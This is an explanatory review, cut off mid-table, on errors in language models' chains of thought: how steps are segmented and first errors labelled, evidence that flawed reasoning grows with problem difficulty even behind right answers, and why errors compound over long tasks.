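# Errors in language models' chains of thought: how they grow with problem difficulty, and how they are found and classified

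## What is a chain of thought, and what counts as an error in one?

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before or alongside its final answer. On a mathematics problem, the model restates the task, applies a formula, simplifies and arrives at a number, much like a student showing their working. Researchers first got models to do this by asking for it in the prompt ("let's think step by step"), and found that models solved more problems when they wrote out their working. People now read chains to check whether the answer holds up and to learn how the model got there, though a chain can be useful for one of these purposes and not the other.

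### How a model writes a chain

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each point the network takes in all the text so far, the question and its own earlier output alike, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the network runs again. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive steps of a chain, its probability is a product:

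P(chain | question) = P(s₁ | question) × P(s₂ | question, s₁) × P(s₃ | question, s₁, s₂) × …

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortened version, in which each step depends on the question and the step just before it. In both versions, a step can influence only later steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares this to improvised speech. A correction has to come after the mistake, which remains in the text.

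Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. During this training the model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded ones, usually those with right answers. According to *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), the trained models use their chains to break problems down, explore several routes and correct earlier mistakes. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 chains from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and these averaged 4,418 tokens.

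Backtracking is the most visible new feature. The working definition in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) covers passages that contain an admission of error or a change of course ("Wait, that's wrong"), but not comparisons between two valid options. The other new feature is self-checking. In the chains that Lee and colleagues mapped, reasoning models checked intermediate results about 19 times per chain and finished answers about 6 times. When a check of an intermediate result led to an explicit correction, the share of correct statements rose from 64% before the check to 84% after it. He and colleagues found that about 68% of the reflections in their collection did not help. The two findings are compatible because the improvement Lee and colleagues measured covers only checks that led to corrections, and He and colleagues deliberately picked chains likely to contain errors.

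### A worked example

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of model-written solutions that mathematicians marked for errors, print a short chain that shows most of the difficulties. The task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, wrote in substance:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so adding or subtracting multiples of 360° changes nothing.
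2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is even, meaning that cos(−θ) = cos θ. Therefore cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

The right answer is 152. Steps 1 and 2 are correct. In step 3, the claim that cosine is symmetric about 180° is true, but the formula given for it is wrong. The correct formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given cos 152° directly. Subtracting the angle from 180° instead flips the sign of the cosine, since cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about +0.88.

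### Cutting a chain into steps

That chain is already divided into four steps. Most chains are not, and a *step* is hard to define. The usual method, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes, is to split the chain at each blank line, but models differ in how often they use blank lines. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a chain in which blank lines separate each equation from the sentence that introduces it, so this method splits one simplification into five or more pieces.

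A second model can be used to split a chain into steps. Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks from their solutions and had a larger model insert new ones, which altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this method for long chains because the cuts change from run to run and the second model may rewrite the text. It instead splits chains at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. The segmentation prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026) keeps the chain's own numbering if there is any, and otherwise asks for a new step at each new inference. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) told the models to tag their own steps while writing. He and colleagues split chains at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the pieces into about 16 larger sections per chain, because human annotators could not handle so many pieces. *TRACES* (2026) lists four families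 of segmentation methods and finds no agreed definition of a step.

How a chain is divided into steps affects its error rate per step. Step 3 above contains a false identity, a substitution and a subtraction. Counted as one step, it is wrong, and one step in four introduces the error. Divided further, it becomes one false step followed by two that apply the false identity correctly. An error rate per step therefore means little without the rule used to divide the steps, and comparing such rates between papers is risky. The location of the first error depends less on the division, because finer steps change its step number but not the formula where it occurs.

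### The first error, and the steps after it

The first error is the earliest step in which the model asserts a false claim or makes an invalid inference. Here it is step 3, which Zheng and colleagues label 2 because they count from zero. Their annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions that affect the solution. A case like this one leaves little room for disagreement.

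Step 4 correctly states that cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, because cosine is even. But its conclusion that n = 28 depends on step 3, which is false. A marker could pass step 4 because its reasoning is valid, or fail it because it relies on a false premise.

Pandit and colleagues count such a step as an error. Their instructions rule out "error carried forward", the examiners' practice of giving credit for correct working on an earlier wrong result. In their example, a chain claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and the second step counts as wrong although the addition is correct. They had competition proofs in mind, where only a wholly correct solution earns full marks. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step with a fault of its own a "native error" and a valid step on a false premise an "accumulation error". *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings,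 passes a locally valid step if it only restates the current state of the argument, and fails it if it uses the earlier mistake to advance the argument. Step 4 fails under that rule because its last few words use the earlier mistake in this way.

Other researchers avoid the question. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because, they argue, the correctness of later steps is debatable. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) excludes every step after the first error from its dataset. This loses little when the chain is short and comes from an ordinary model, which rarely recovers from a mistake, but with a reasoning model it discards the recoveries. Suppose the chain had gone on to a fifth step: "But cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so the reflection should be 360° − 208° = 152°." Yang and colleagues would count this step as correct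 under their rule of error cessation, which covers any step that repairs the mistake or starts afresh without error. Under their companion rule, error propagation, a step that merely builds on the mistake is wrong.

So two careful teams can mark the same chain and report different numbers of wrong steps, but they will mostly agree on where the first error is. Recording the first error is therefore safer than counting every wrong step.

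### Right answers, wrong steps

A process error is an error in any step, whether or not the final answer is right. There are four possible cases, since the final answer can be right or wrong and the steps may or may not contain an error. Qwen2-7B-Instruct generated the chain in the bottom-right case below, and the other three are invented variants of it.

| | All steps sound | At least one step unsound |
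|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, so n = 152 | The false identity, used twice: cos 208° = cos 28°, and cos 28° = cos 152°, so n = 152 |
| **Wrong answer** | The chain derives 152, but the answer line reads 125 | The false identity, used once: n = 28 |

In the top-right case, two sign errors cancel. A program that compares only final answers would accept this solution, and much of the training of reasoning models relies on such programs. Pandit and colleagues write that a correct answer is necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution. The bottom-left case, a wrong answer with no faulty step, is rare. Zheng and colleagues found it in fewer than 1% of solutions, which they excluded. A strict marker would also count miscopying the answer as a faulty step, which would leave no solutions in this category.

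### Exploration that the model later drops

Most of the errors counted in a long chain have no connection to the final answer, which the table does not show. Lee and colleagues linked each statement in the chains of three reasoning models to the earlier statements it drew on, and had another model judge whether each inference was valid. Of the erroneous statements, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, and many of these were on routes the model tried and gave up. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

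Some of these are hardly errors. A proof by contradiction starts from a claim that the writer expects to refute. If a chain reads "Suppose cos 208° = cos 28°; but one is negative and the other positive, so no", nothing is wrong with it. Without the word "Suppose", the same line would contain an error and a correction. Lee and colleagues argue that markers should judge deliberate assumptions by other standards, such as whether they were plausible or whether the chain covered all the cases.

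Abandoning a line of reasoning can also be an error. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes justified switches, away from a line that could no longer succeed, from premature ones, away from a line that still could. The wording ("Alternatively…") is the same in both cases, so the team used puzzles for which a program can compute whether a solution is still reachable. Half of the switches that a simple search for such words had flagged as premature turned out to be justified. Even so, human experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that the team's own method flagged as premature switches, compared with 78% for unsupported deductions. A marker has less evidence on open-ended problems, where no program can determine which lines could still succeed.

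### Three meanings of "difficult"

Testing whether errors grow with difficulty requires a definition of difficulty. People can rate problems, as with the five levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. Difficulty can also be measured by the number of steps a solution requires. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) cites work that defines a problem's intrinsic complexity as the minimum number of computational steps. This differs from the number of steps a model writes, since models can ramble on easy problems. Difficulty can also be defined relative to a given model, as how often it fails the task.

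The cosine problem needs about two steps, one subtraction and one reflection, and a student who knows the identities would find it routine. Its difficulty for Qwen2-7B-Instruct is unknown, because one failed attempt is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared the three kinds of measure on a large scale. They took the recorded results of thousands of language models and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β with probability

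P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. This gives each problem a difficulty for models in general, which mostly did not match the human measures. The required number of steps correlated with this difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and at −0.08 on MATH (1 means perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 means none). *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and models' error rates.

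*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that the median difficulty for models rises with the human-assigned level on a 500-problem subset of MATH, with exceptions such as the easiest geometry problems. Difficulty for models also varies more within the higher levels, so human levels can predict the average difficulty of a large group of problems fairly well while being a poor guide to any single problem.

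If difficulty is model-relative, so that "hard" means "the model often fails", then wrong answers are more common on hard problems by definition. Whether right answers on those problems also rest on more faulty steps is an empirical question.

### Correct and faithful

A chain of thought is correct if its claims are true and its inferences are valid, which a mathematician can check from the text alone. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful case in which information flows from the prompt to the chain and from the chain to the answer. In the unfaithful case, information also flows directly from the prompt to the answer, and the chain may contribute little to the answer.

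Correctness and faithfulness can occur separately. Suppose a model memorized the answer to the cosine problem, 152, during training. If it writes a flawless derivation but would have answered 152 whatever the derivation contained, its chain is correct but unfaithful. The real chain, which ends in 28, is wrong, but it is a faithful record of how the model went wrong if the network did use the false identity in step 3, which we can't tell from the text alone.

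Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, which Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *FaithCoT-Bench* as the basic obstacle to judging whether a chain of thought is faithful to it. Two experts labelled over a thousand chains from four models by outward signs, such as skipped steps or reasons that seemed to be added to fit an answer already chosen. Of the 790 chains with right answers, they judged 185 unfaithful, and of the 393 with wrong answers, they judged 189 faithful. Faithfulness and correctness are therefore separate properties, but the exact figures deserve some caution. One of the two main grounds for the label "unfaithful" was that a chain had gaps or contradictions. Such chains are usually incorrect as well, so part of the overlap between wrong and unfaithful comes from the labelling.

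The field's terminology can blur the difference between faithfulness and correctness. Under one of the two definitions in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a chain is faithful when every step matches the true solution, which is just correctness. By that definition, the model with the stored answer would count as perfectly faithful, even though its derivation had no influence on its answer.

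## Do errors become more frequent as problems get harder?

Models make more errors in their chains of thought as problems get harder for them, and this seems to be true even of chains that end in the right answer. The error rate on a given problem therefore depends on the model. In 2024, good open models made mistakes in about half of their solutions that reached the right answer on one set of Olympiad-level problems. By late 2026, the strongest models were making their mistakes in research mathematics.

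Only the finding about right answers is a real discovery, since hard problems get more wrong answers by definition. Chains that reach right answers could have contained as few errors on hard problems as on easy ones.

### The ProcessBench result

The first direct evidence that they are not came, by the team's own account, from Zheng and colleagues in December 2024. They took problems from four public collections: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (mostly competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each collection, the team then sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three, for a total of 3,400.

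The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. They identified the earliest wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none. Three people marked each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. Annotators also hesitated over competition problems they were not sure how to solve, so the team gave them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking every step.

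Among the solutions with right answers, the share containing an error rose from one collection to the next:

| Collection | Right-answer solutions | With an error | Share | Average steps | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 5.2 | 0.7% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 6.5 | 3.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 8.8 | 4.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 8.3 | 8.4% |

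(The last column is a rough calculation from the others, explained below. The average steps cover wrong-answer solutions as well.)

On Omni-MATH, a right answer left the odds of sound working at about even.

Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share with flawed reasoning was higher on the harder collections for every model, and no model was much worse than the others. The shares were probably similar, even between models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, because the count includes only the problems each model got right, and a weak model mostly gets right the problems that are easy for it. The samples are also small, at roughly 60 right-answer solutions per model on each Olympiad-level collection.

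The first error tended to come early, often within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and between the second and sixth steps on the two harder collections. This is partly an effect of the measure, since a late step can contain the first error only if every earlier step was correct. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that models reason well for a long time and then go wrong near the end.

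Annotators also agreed less on harder problems. On GSM8K, the first three annotators gave the same answer for 95.9% of the solutions eventually labelled sound and 66.7% of those labelled flawed. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. Lower agreement on flawed solutions is expected, because all three annotators have to name the same step. The drop from GSM8K to Omni-MATH is more worrying, because it means the labels are least certain where the reported error share is highest.

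### How well the result holds up

There are several ways in which this rise could be an artefact, and most of them can be checked with arithmetic.

**Balanced sampling.** Because the team fixed the number of right and wrong answers, the total number of flawed solutions in the benchmark shows nothing about how often models err. The shares in the table escape this problem, since they concern right answers only. To get from there to an overall rate, one needs the model's accuracy. If a model answers a fraction *a* of the problems correctly, and a fraction *q* of those right-answer chains contain an error, then

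share of chains with an error ≈ (1 − a) + a × q

because nearly every wrong answer has a wrong step behind it. Take an invented model that gets 90% of GSM8K and 30% of Omni-MATH right. About 13% of its GSM8K chains would contain an error, and about 86% of its Omni-MATH chains.

**Discarded solutions.** If Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of the right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, and all of those were sound, the share of right-answer solutions with an error would be 36% instead of 52%. If they discarded half, again all sound, the share would be 26%, still seven times the GSM8K figure. The gap would close only if they discarded many GSM8K solutions that were mostly flawed and Omni-MATH solutions that were mostly sound, and there is no reason to expect that. They suspect that the discarded solutions included some to the hardest problems. If so, the hard collections in the benchmark are a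 little easier than the originals, and the true rise in errors is steeper.

Harder problems get longer solutions, which have more places to go wrong. If each step had the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, a chain of *n* steps would contain an error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. On GSM8K, an error share of 3.5% over 5.2 steps gives an *e* of about 0.7%. With the same *e*, the expected share for an average Omni-MATH solution of 8.3 steps is 5.5%, about a tenth of what the annotators found. Length therefore accounts for very little of the rise here, and the individual steps must have got worse. Comparing rates per step between papers is risky, but here the same model divided all the solutions by the same rule. Still, one step of an Olympiad solution may contain more reasoning than one step of a grade-school solution.

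The team excluded four models with low accuracy from the two hardest collections, which, if anything, should have made the results there look better. A bug also kept two of the larger models out of MATH, which may have slightly raised the figure for MATH. Neither exclusion matters much, because errors become more frequent on harder problems within each model.

A stronger objection is that the rise may partly reflect what counts as an error. Annotators were told to count a missing justification as an error if the solution needs it. Models have many more chances to omit one in an Olympiad problem with a numerical answer than in grade-school arithmetic. For example, a model can notice a pattern in the first few cases, assert without proof that it always holds, and be right. Some of the rise probably comes from leaps of this kind rather than from false statements, but how much is unknown because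 the team did not ask annotators to record the type of error.

The twelve models tested in ProcessBench are old, and recalculating the results cannot correct for that. None was a reasoning model, and their solutions to the hard problems ran to eight or nine steps, far shorter than the thousands of tokens a reasoning model writes. The direction of the ProcessBench result probably carries over to reasoning models, but the figure of 51.8% probably does not.

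### Raising the difficulty within one kind of problem

GSM8K and Omni-MATH differ in topic and in how much similar material the models' training data contains, as well as in difficulty. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes most of these differences by using 40 templates, each of which generates one kind of problem at any size. In one template, the task is to count the paths across a grid with blocked cells, and complexity is the size of the grid. In others, the task is to evaluate an arithmetic expression, where complexity is the number of operations, or to find the rank of a matrix, where it is the size of the matrix. A program computes the answers, so errors in the answer key are unlikely to distort the results.

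The accuracy of 2025's frontier models fell to nearly zero as problems became more complex, even though the models had room to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers from the same year, found a similar drop in accuracy on puzzles.

This is clearer evidence than ProcessBench that difficulty itself causes failures, but it concerns final answers, and a wrong answer on a large instance can have several causes. When Sun and colleagues read the chains, they found that some models reached the correct solution early, then spent many tokens verifying it. Others abandoned a correct approach while trying to correct themselves, and compounded early mistakes. Some of the low accuracy came from models that seemed to avoid tedious calculations rather than do them wrongly. A model that guesses a total instead of listing 400 cases has failed the problem, but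 its chain may contain no false arithmetic.

The team also trained some Qwen models with reinforcement learning on the simpler instances of a template. The training helped on easy and medium instances but did little for the most complex ones. So the difficulty at which errors become common can change with training, even on problems of the same form.

One shouldn't read too much into the zero at the far end. A person without a calculator also fails at some size of matrix.

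### Easy problems are not free of errors

Errors are less frequent on easy problems, but they do not disappear. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, using a measure of how hard people would find each item. The models did better on items that people find easy, but even the larger and more heavily trained versions made mistakes in every range of easy items. These versions also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier versions had avoided.

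Newer models do far better on addition, but the same pattern persists on more advanced material. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Claude Opus wrote proofs of classical results in three separate runs. Two experts reviewed the 29 proofs that a checking procedure had flagged as wrong and confirmed that 26 were. The team placed 371 proofs in just one of its categories of acceptable proof, so the errors made up at most about 7% of the total.

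The team then asked the model to prove the same 26 results again under the same constraints, and every new proof was acceptable. The model could evidently prove these results but made mistakes on some attempts, so it makes sense to measure difficulty by how often a model fails rather than by whether it can succeed.

### Newer models, and faulty questions

Datasets of graded steps from recent frontier models often cover only one level of difficulty and so can't show whether errors become more frequent as problems get harder. For example, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found an error in 24 of 154 chains that reached the right answer on very hard physics questions. In the competition-level proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected, about 58% of the steps were correct.

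*SciVQR* (2026), a benchmark of science questions that come with images, compares chains of thought across difficulty levels. It scores them on five criteria, including missing steps and hallucination, and the scores fall from easy to medium to hard questions. Reasoning models score higher at every level. One criterion is called "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with an expert's solution, so it is closer to correctness. *SciVQR* supports the direction of the ProcessBench result, but it doesn't give a comparable error rate because its scores combine errors with faults such as redundancy.

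There is much more data on final answers, but a good deal of it is wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks and decide whether the model, the automatic grader or the question was at fault. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations, the model was at fault in 4 of 152 cases. In one of the other cases, a grader had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had (√6/18)P, which is equal.

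The team corrected the grading, repaired or removed the bad questions and ran the models again. The table gives the average accuracy over four attempts, except that the uncorrected CritPt score averages five:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol, uncorrected | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 83.0% | 92.1% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad) | 26.5% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
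| PRISM-Physics (advanced) | 13.0% | 94.6% | 84.8% | 87.8% |
| HLE-Physics (written by experts) | 47.3% | 78.7% | 75.7% | 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| CritPt (research frontier) | 32.3% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 54.6% |

GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on undergraduate questions and 32% on research-level ones before the corrections, and 92% and 87.5% after them. Almost all of the apparent decline came from faults in the tests. Hard questions are also hard to write and to mark, so faults in a test can be mistaken for faults in the model. Mathematics tests have this problem too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI of its own FrontierMath collection, in which people found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

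After the corrections, Gemini 3.1 Pro still drops 36 points between undergraduate and research-level physics, from 91% to 55%, while another model loses about 5 points on much the same questions. The error rate on the CritPt questions therefore depends on which model is answering them.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair. All three models ran at the High reasoning setting, except on CritPt, where GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 ran at Max. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones helps that model most. The models may also have seen some of the public questions during training, which would raise the scores in the upper half of the table. These problems seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on CritPt.

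A similar spread appears in graded proofs. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked models' university-level proofs and passed those that were logically complete apart from minor gaps. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about ordinary differential equations, where a standard method usually works, but on only 27.3% in combinatorics and 15.8% in graph theory. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 89.5% in graph theory. Although all the problems are at university level, graph theory was far harder than differential equations for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not especially hard for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

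There is good evidence that errors in final answers and whole proofs become more frequent as problems get harder for the model. For right answers with unsound steps, the evidence comes mostly from ProcessBench and is partly an inference, because Zheng and colleagues grouped problems by the collection they came from, not by how often each model failed them. The inference is reasonable because the collections that were harder for people were also harder for the models. A more direct test would sort each model's chains that reached the right answer by its failure rate on the same problem.

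### Research mathematics

Mathematicians have had to use their own unpublished work to find problems that the best models of 2026 often get wrong. The organisers of the First Proof project do this by collecting statements that came up in their research and whose proofs nobody has yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in the first batch. After hearing from experts, the company thought that at least five attempts were likely correct. It had been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

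The first batch had no official grading. The organisers added it for the second, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes as a more formal benchmark, built and graded between March and June 2026. Four systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 submissions, and at least two specialists refereed each one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that on seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a submission that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reached this standard on six problems. Referees asked it for major revisions on one more and rejected its submissions on two, and technical failures prevented a submission on the last.

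A proof that referees would accept with "minor revisions" can still contain real errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the same submissions to test error-finding programs. It excluded the system with the most errors and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, 13 contained errors, with 24 different errors in total. Because the proofs were selected, this is not an overall error rate, but it suggests that many proofs needing only minor revisions had real faults. A third batch followed in October 2026 with new problems and a new scoring scheme, so its results can't show whether systems improved between batches.

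On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

Sign errors are now worth reporting in harder mathematics than they used to be. In 2024, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model, lost a sign in school trigonometry when it turned cos 208° into cos 28°. In 2026, a much stronger model also lost a sign in a group of manuscripts that included one on Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry.

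The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, which is only a lower bound on the share with errors. It includes only errors that people found within a day and that were serious enough for a withdrawal. OpenAI had not checked everything by computer, and it warned in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that some results without a machine-checkable version "could have issues".

The manuscripts are also a selection. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers roughly 9% of them. The other attempts presumably include a great many failures, which would mean that the model usually did not succeed on the full list. The manuscripts were also written up after the reasoning, so the chains of thought that led to them may be full of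 wrong turns that the manuscripts don't show.

Another set of eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, shows how loose a lower bound can be. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool named OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, so a count of failed results would have been zero.

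This fits with the more favourable verdict in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). Sienicki and Sienicki examined the record of human checks on ten results that OpenAI had announced in August, and found no confirmed substantive error still standing in any principal result. They assessed other people's reviews rather than reconstructing all ten proofs, and considered the principal results rather than every step. A true theorem with a faulty step in its proof would therefore pass, much as an Olympiad solution with unsound working can still reach the right answer.

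Some of these faulty steps do invalidate the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript on a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, OSVerify found a major error in it, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

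## Why would longer and harder problems produce more errors?

A longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and models can also get less accurate as a task goes on. These effects cause most failures on long mechanical tasks, such as keeping a running total of a hundred numbers. They cause a much smaller share of failures on hard problems with short solutions, where a model may go wrong at the third step because it chose the wrong method. Much of the public argument about whether reasoning models can reason comes from confusing long problems with hard ones.

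### How small errors compound

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that this chance doesn't depend on what came before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of t steps without an error is then pᵗ. Solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes with probability s:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's horizon length as the number of steps it can complete with a success probability of s. For s = 0.5, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, the horizon is about 693 steps. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The horizon at s = 0.5 is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error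 rate doubles the horizon.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small improvements in models matter more than they appear to. Others have used it to argue that long chains are bound to fail. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token at a time). Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, works through this pessimistic argument to reject it. Under the argument's assumptions, a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would finish 10,000 tokens without an error less than 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would do so less than 0.005% of the time.

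Reasoning models often write chains of several thousand tokens and still reach the right answer. Either their accuracy per token is extremely high, or the assumptions behind pᵗ are wrong. There is good evidence against each of those assumptions.

The assumption that models never repair a mistake is the easiest to reject, because most of the erroneous statements Lee and colleagues found in long chains never reached the final answer. Correction can matter as much as accuracy. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine in ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error. Its horizon, the number of steps it can take before its chance of having no lasting error falls to half, rises from 69 to 693.

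The probability p that a step is correct also varies between problems. Individual steps in ProcessBench were wrong more often on the Olympiad collections. p can also fall as the model works through a single task, even if every step is equally easy.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test this, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 14 and "chair" for −60, a model that receives "apple" and then "chair" should report 14 and then −46.

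The team gave this task to open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to report the total without writing out their working. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69. The trends were the same when models wrote a chain of thought.

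Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns alone do not explain the drop.

The decline could come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*, in which a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its past ones are in the text.

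Larger models handle long tasks better. After an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But they still self-conditioned, making more errors when the history contained errors, and if anything they did so more than small models. The team suggests this is because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a long run of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

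Reasoning did remove the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards task success, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. Second, the setup deletes the chains from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more or less afresh, and the chains the team read did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models also improved when the team cut old turns out of their context, which is some evidence for the second reason. Asking models to check their previous totals did not solve the problem. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

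This result is weaker evidence about chains of thought than it seems, because the planted errors were in answers from earlier turns. A reasoning model that ignores a wrong total from an earlier turn might still build on a false equation in the chain it is currently writing.

The running total is also an artificial task, so the team read other researchers' notes on failed runs of more realistic tasks by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The failures resembled self-conditioning in roughly 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These estimates are loose, since an agent may repeat a bad search simply because it can't come up with a better one.

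In a further test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the compounding formula to their results, with s = 0.8:

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
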